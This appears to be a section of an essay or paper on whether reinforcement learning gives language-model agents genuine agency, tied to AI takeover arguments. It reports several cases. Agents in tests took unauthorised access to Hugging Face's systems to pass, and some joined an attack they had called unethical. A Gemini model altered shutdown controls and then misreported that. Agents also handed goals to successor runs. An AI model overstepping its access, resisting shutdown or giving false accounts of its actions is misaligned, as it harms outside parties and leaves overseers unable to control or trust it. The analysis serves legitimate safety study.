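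Training contributes unevenly to autonomy. It lets a model use what it has learned to choose its next step, so engineers need not write out the procedure, but it doesn't usually give the model a task of its own. *Agency in Humans and AI* notes that current systems get their goals mostly from the people who operate them. For example, a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and the taxi decides how to get there. The working paper adds that the concept of agency doesn't require this arrangement, since humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans. At Hugging Face the agents organised large projects that nobody had asked for, but these projects all grew out of tests that OpenAI had assigned.

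A model's efficacy comes first from access, which engineers can give it without further training. Reinforcement learning adds skill in using that access, and the skill can matter as much as the access. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems through their own actions, without OpenAI granting it, so the designers' list of permitted tools was a poor guide to what the agents could affect.

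A reward at the end of a long task also favours planning, because early steps earn nothing unless later ones use them. Everitt and colleagues found that models could often do the parts of a job better than the whole, and training on complete jobs addresses that weakness. But long plans can still be bad, and some agents in the ExploitGym tests planned over days while misunderstanding important parts of their situation. Some pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's computers were connected to their test, and METR could not find out whether they had good reason to think so. Others confidently predicted events from very little data and were wrong.

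Intentionality, which means acting for reasons that a system can examine and endorse or reject, is the hardest to judge. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and then joined it, so they seem to have considered a reason against acting and set it aside. But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that caused its action. In *Instrumental Choices*, one Gemini model modified the shutdown controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches do not prove deliberate deception. Training that rewards only the result does not reward a model for describing its reasons accurately, and it rewards misdescription when a flattering report scores better. So reinforcement learning may produce more text about reasons without making the model better at acting on reasons it has examined.

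### Whether the goals have to be the system's own

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue that competence over long tasks is not enough for genuine agency. They examine five structures in AI agents: goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence depends on workflows engineers have built around it, and "agentive" only if all five structures are inside the system. They connect this with Descartes, who based agency on independent thought.

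One proposed design would break large goals into smaller ones, maintain an identity that develops over time, use a separately trained model of the world to simulate what might happen, and learn when to deliberate and when to act. A passage quoted by the writer Stephen Downes describes a fuller notion of agency, in which a system learns continuously by updating its own parameters from experience in use. By this standard, a model whose parameters engineers have fixed falls short, regardless of the rewards used to train it. Butlin, by contrast, counts a DQN as an agent even when its parameters are frozen.

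*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that systems built on language models have intrinsic defects of agency, and that researchers need to measure these defects before they can reduce them. It concludes that such systems are not agents in the normal sense, though they may still be useful.

Xing and colleagues are right that the software around a model can make it look more capable of directing itself than it is. If a program reminds the model of its goal at every step, the model may be unable to keep track of the goal on its own. Running the model without the program would show whether it can. Training over long tasks plausibly teaches the network to do some of what the program does, because a model that loses track of its goal halfway through fails and earns no reward. So even on their view, reinforcement learning could bring a system closer to agency,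 at least in decision-making and self-regulation.

The Hugging Face incident fits their two categories badly because the goal came from outside the agents, but much of the regulation came from the agents themselves. OpenAI supplied the tests, and the agents developed their own practices, with mixed success, for assigning work, claiming ownership of projects and letting one another veto risky steps. As with R1 and its copies, the distinction makes little difference to anyone harmed.

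The distinction does matter for how the behaviour could be stopped. Changing the prompt removes a goal that comes entirely from the prompt, but if training has made a network seek high scores whatever the prompt, a new prompt may only give it a different test to cheat on. *Critique of Agent Model* also discusses how people could audit and control agentive systems, and predicts that these systems will remain under human oversight. Such oversight would be harder to ensure for a system that kept changing its own connections, since a test of its behaviour in March might be a poor guide to its behaviour in June.

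### From a task to a lasting goal

Training over long tasks strengthens the agency premise more than training on single answers does, because it gives a model practice at pursuing a result in a world it doesn't control. Some current systems clearly pursue results in this way. The agents at Hugging Face behaved much like Carlsmith's planners, whose objectives can be short-lived. They also sought access to another company's computers just to get a passing score. This is a small example of Dung's fourth premise, that systems will seek power because it helps with other goals. The evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause is much weaker, because none of these studies compares the same model with and without it.

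Disempowering humanity would take more than minimal agency, and more than these agents showed. A system would need a goal that outlasted its task and gave it a reason to control people. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. Training that ends each episode with the task doesn't reward anything that happens later, so it doesn't directly favour longer-lasting goals.

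However, a goal might last in another way, if later agents take it up. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same test and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the work. The effort didn't depend entirely on such notes. On 6 July, before these tests began, OpenAI had switched to a fresh system and, by its account, erased the messages that earlier agents had left for one another. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had begun leaving messages again. They didn't need to remember the earlier effort, because similar networks facing similar tests arrived at the same idea. Ending a run stops one agent from pursuing its goal, but the next run starts with whatever tendencies training left in the network.
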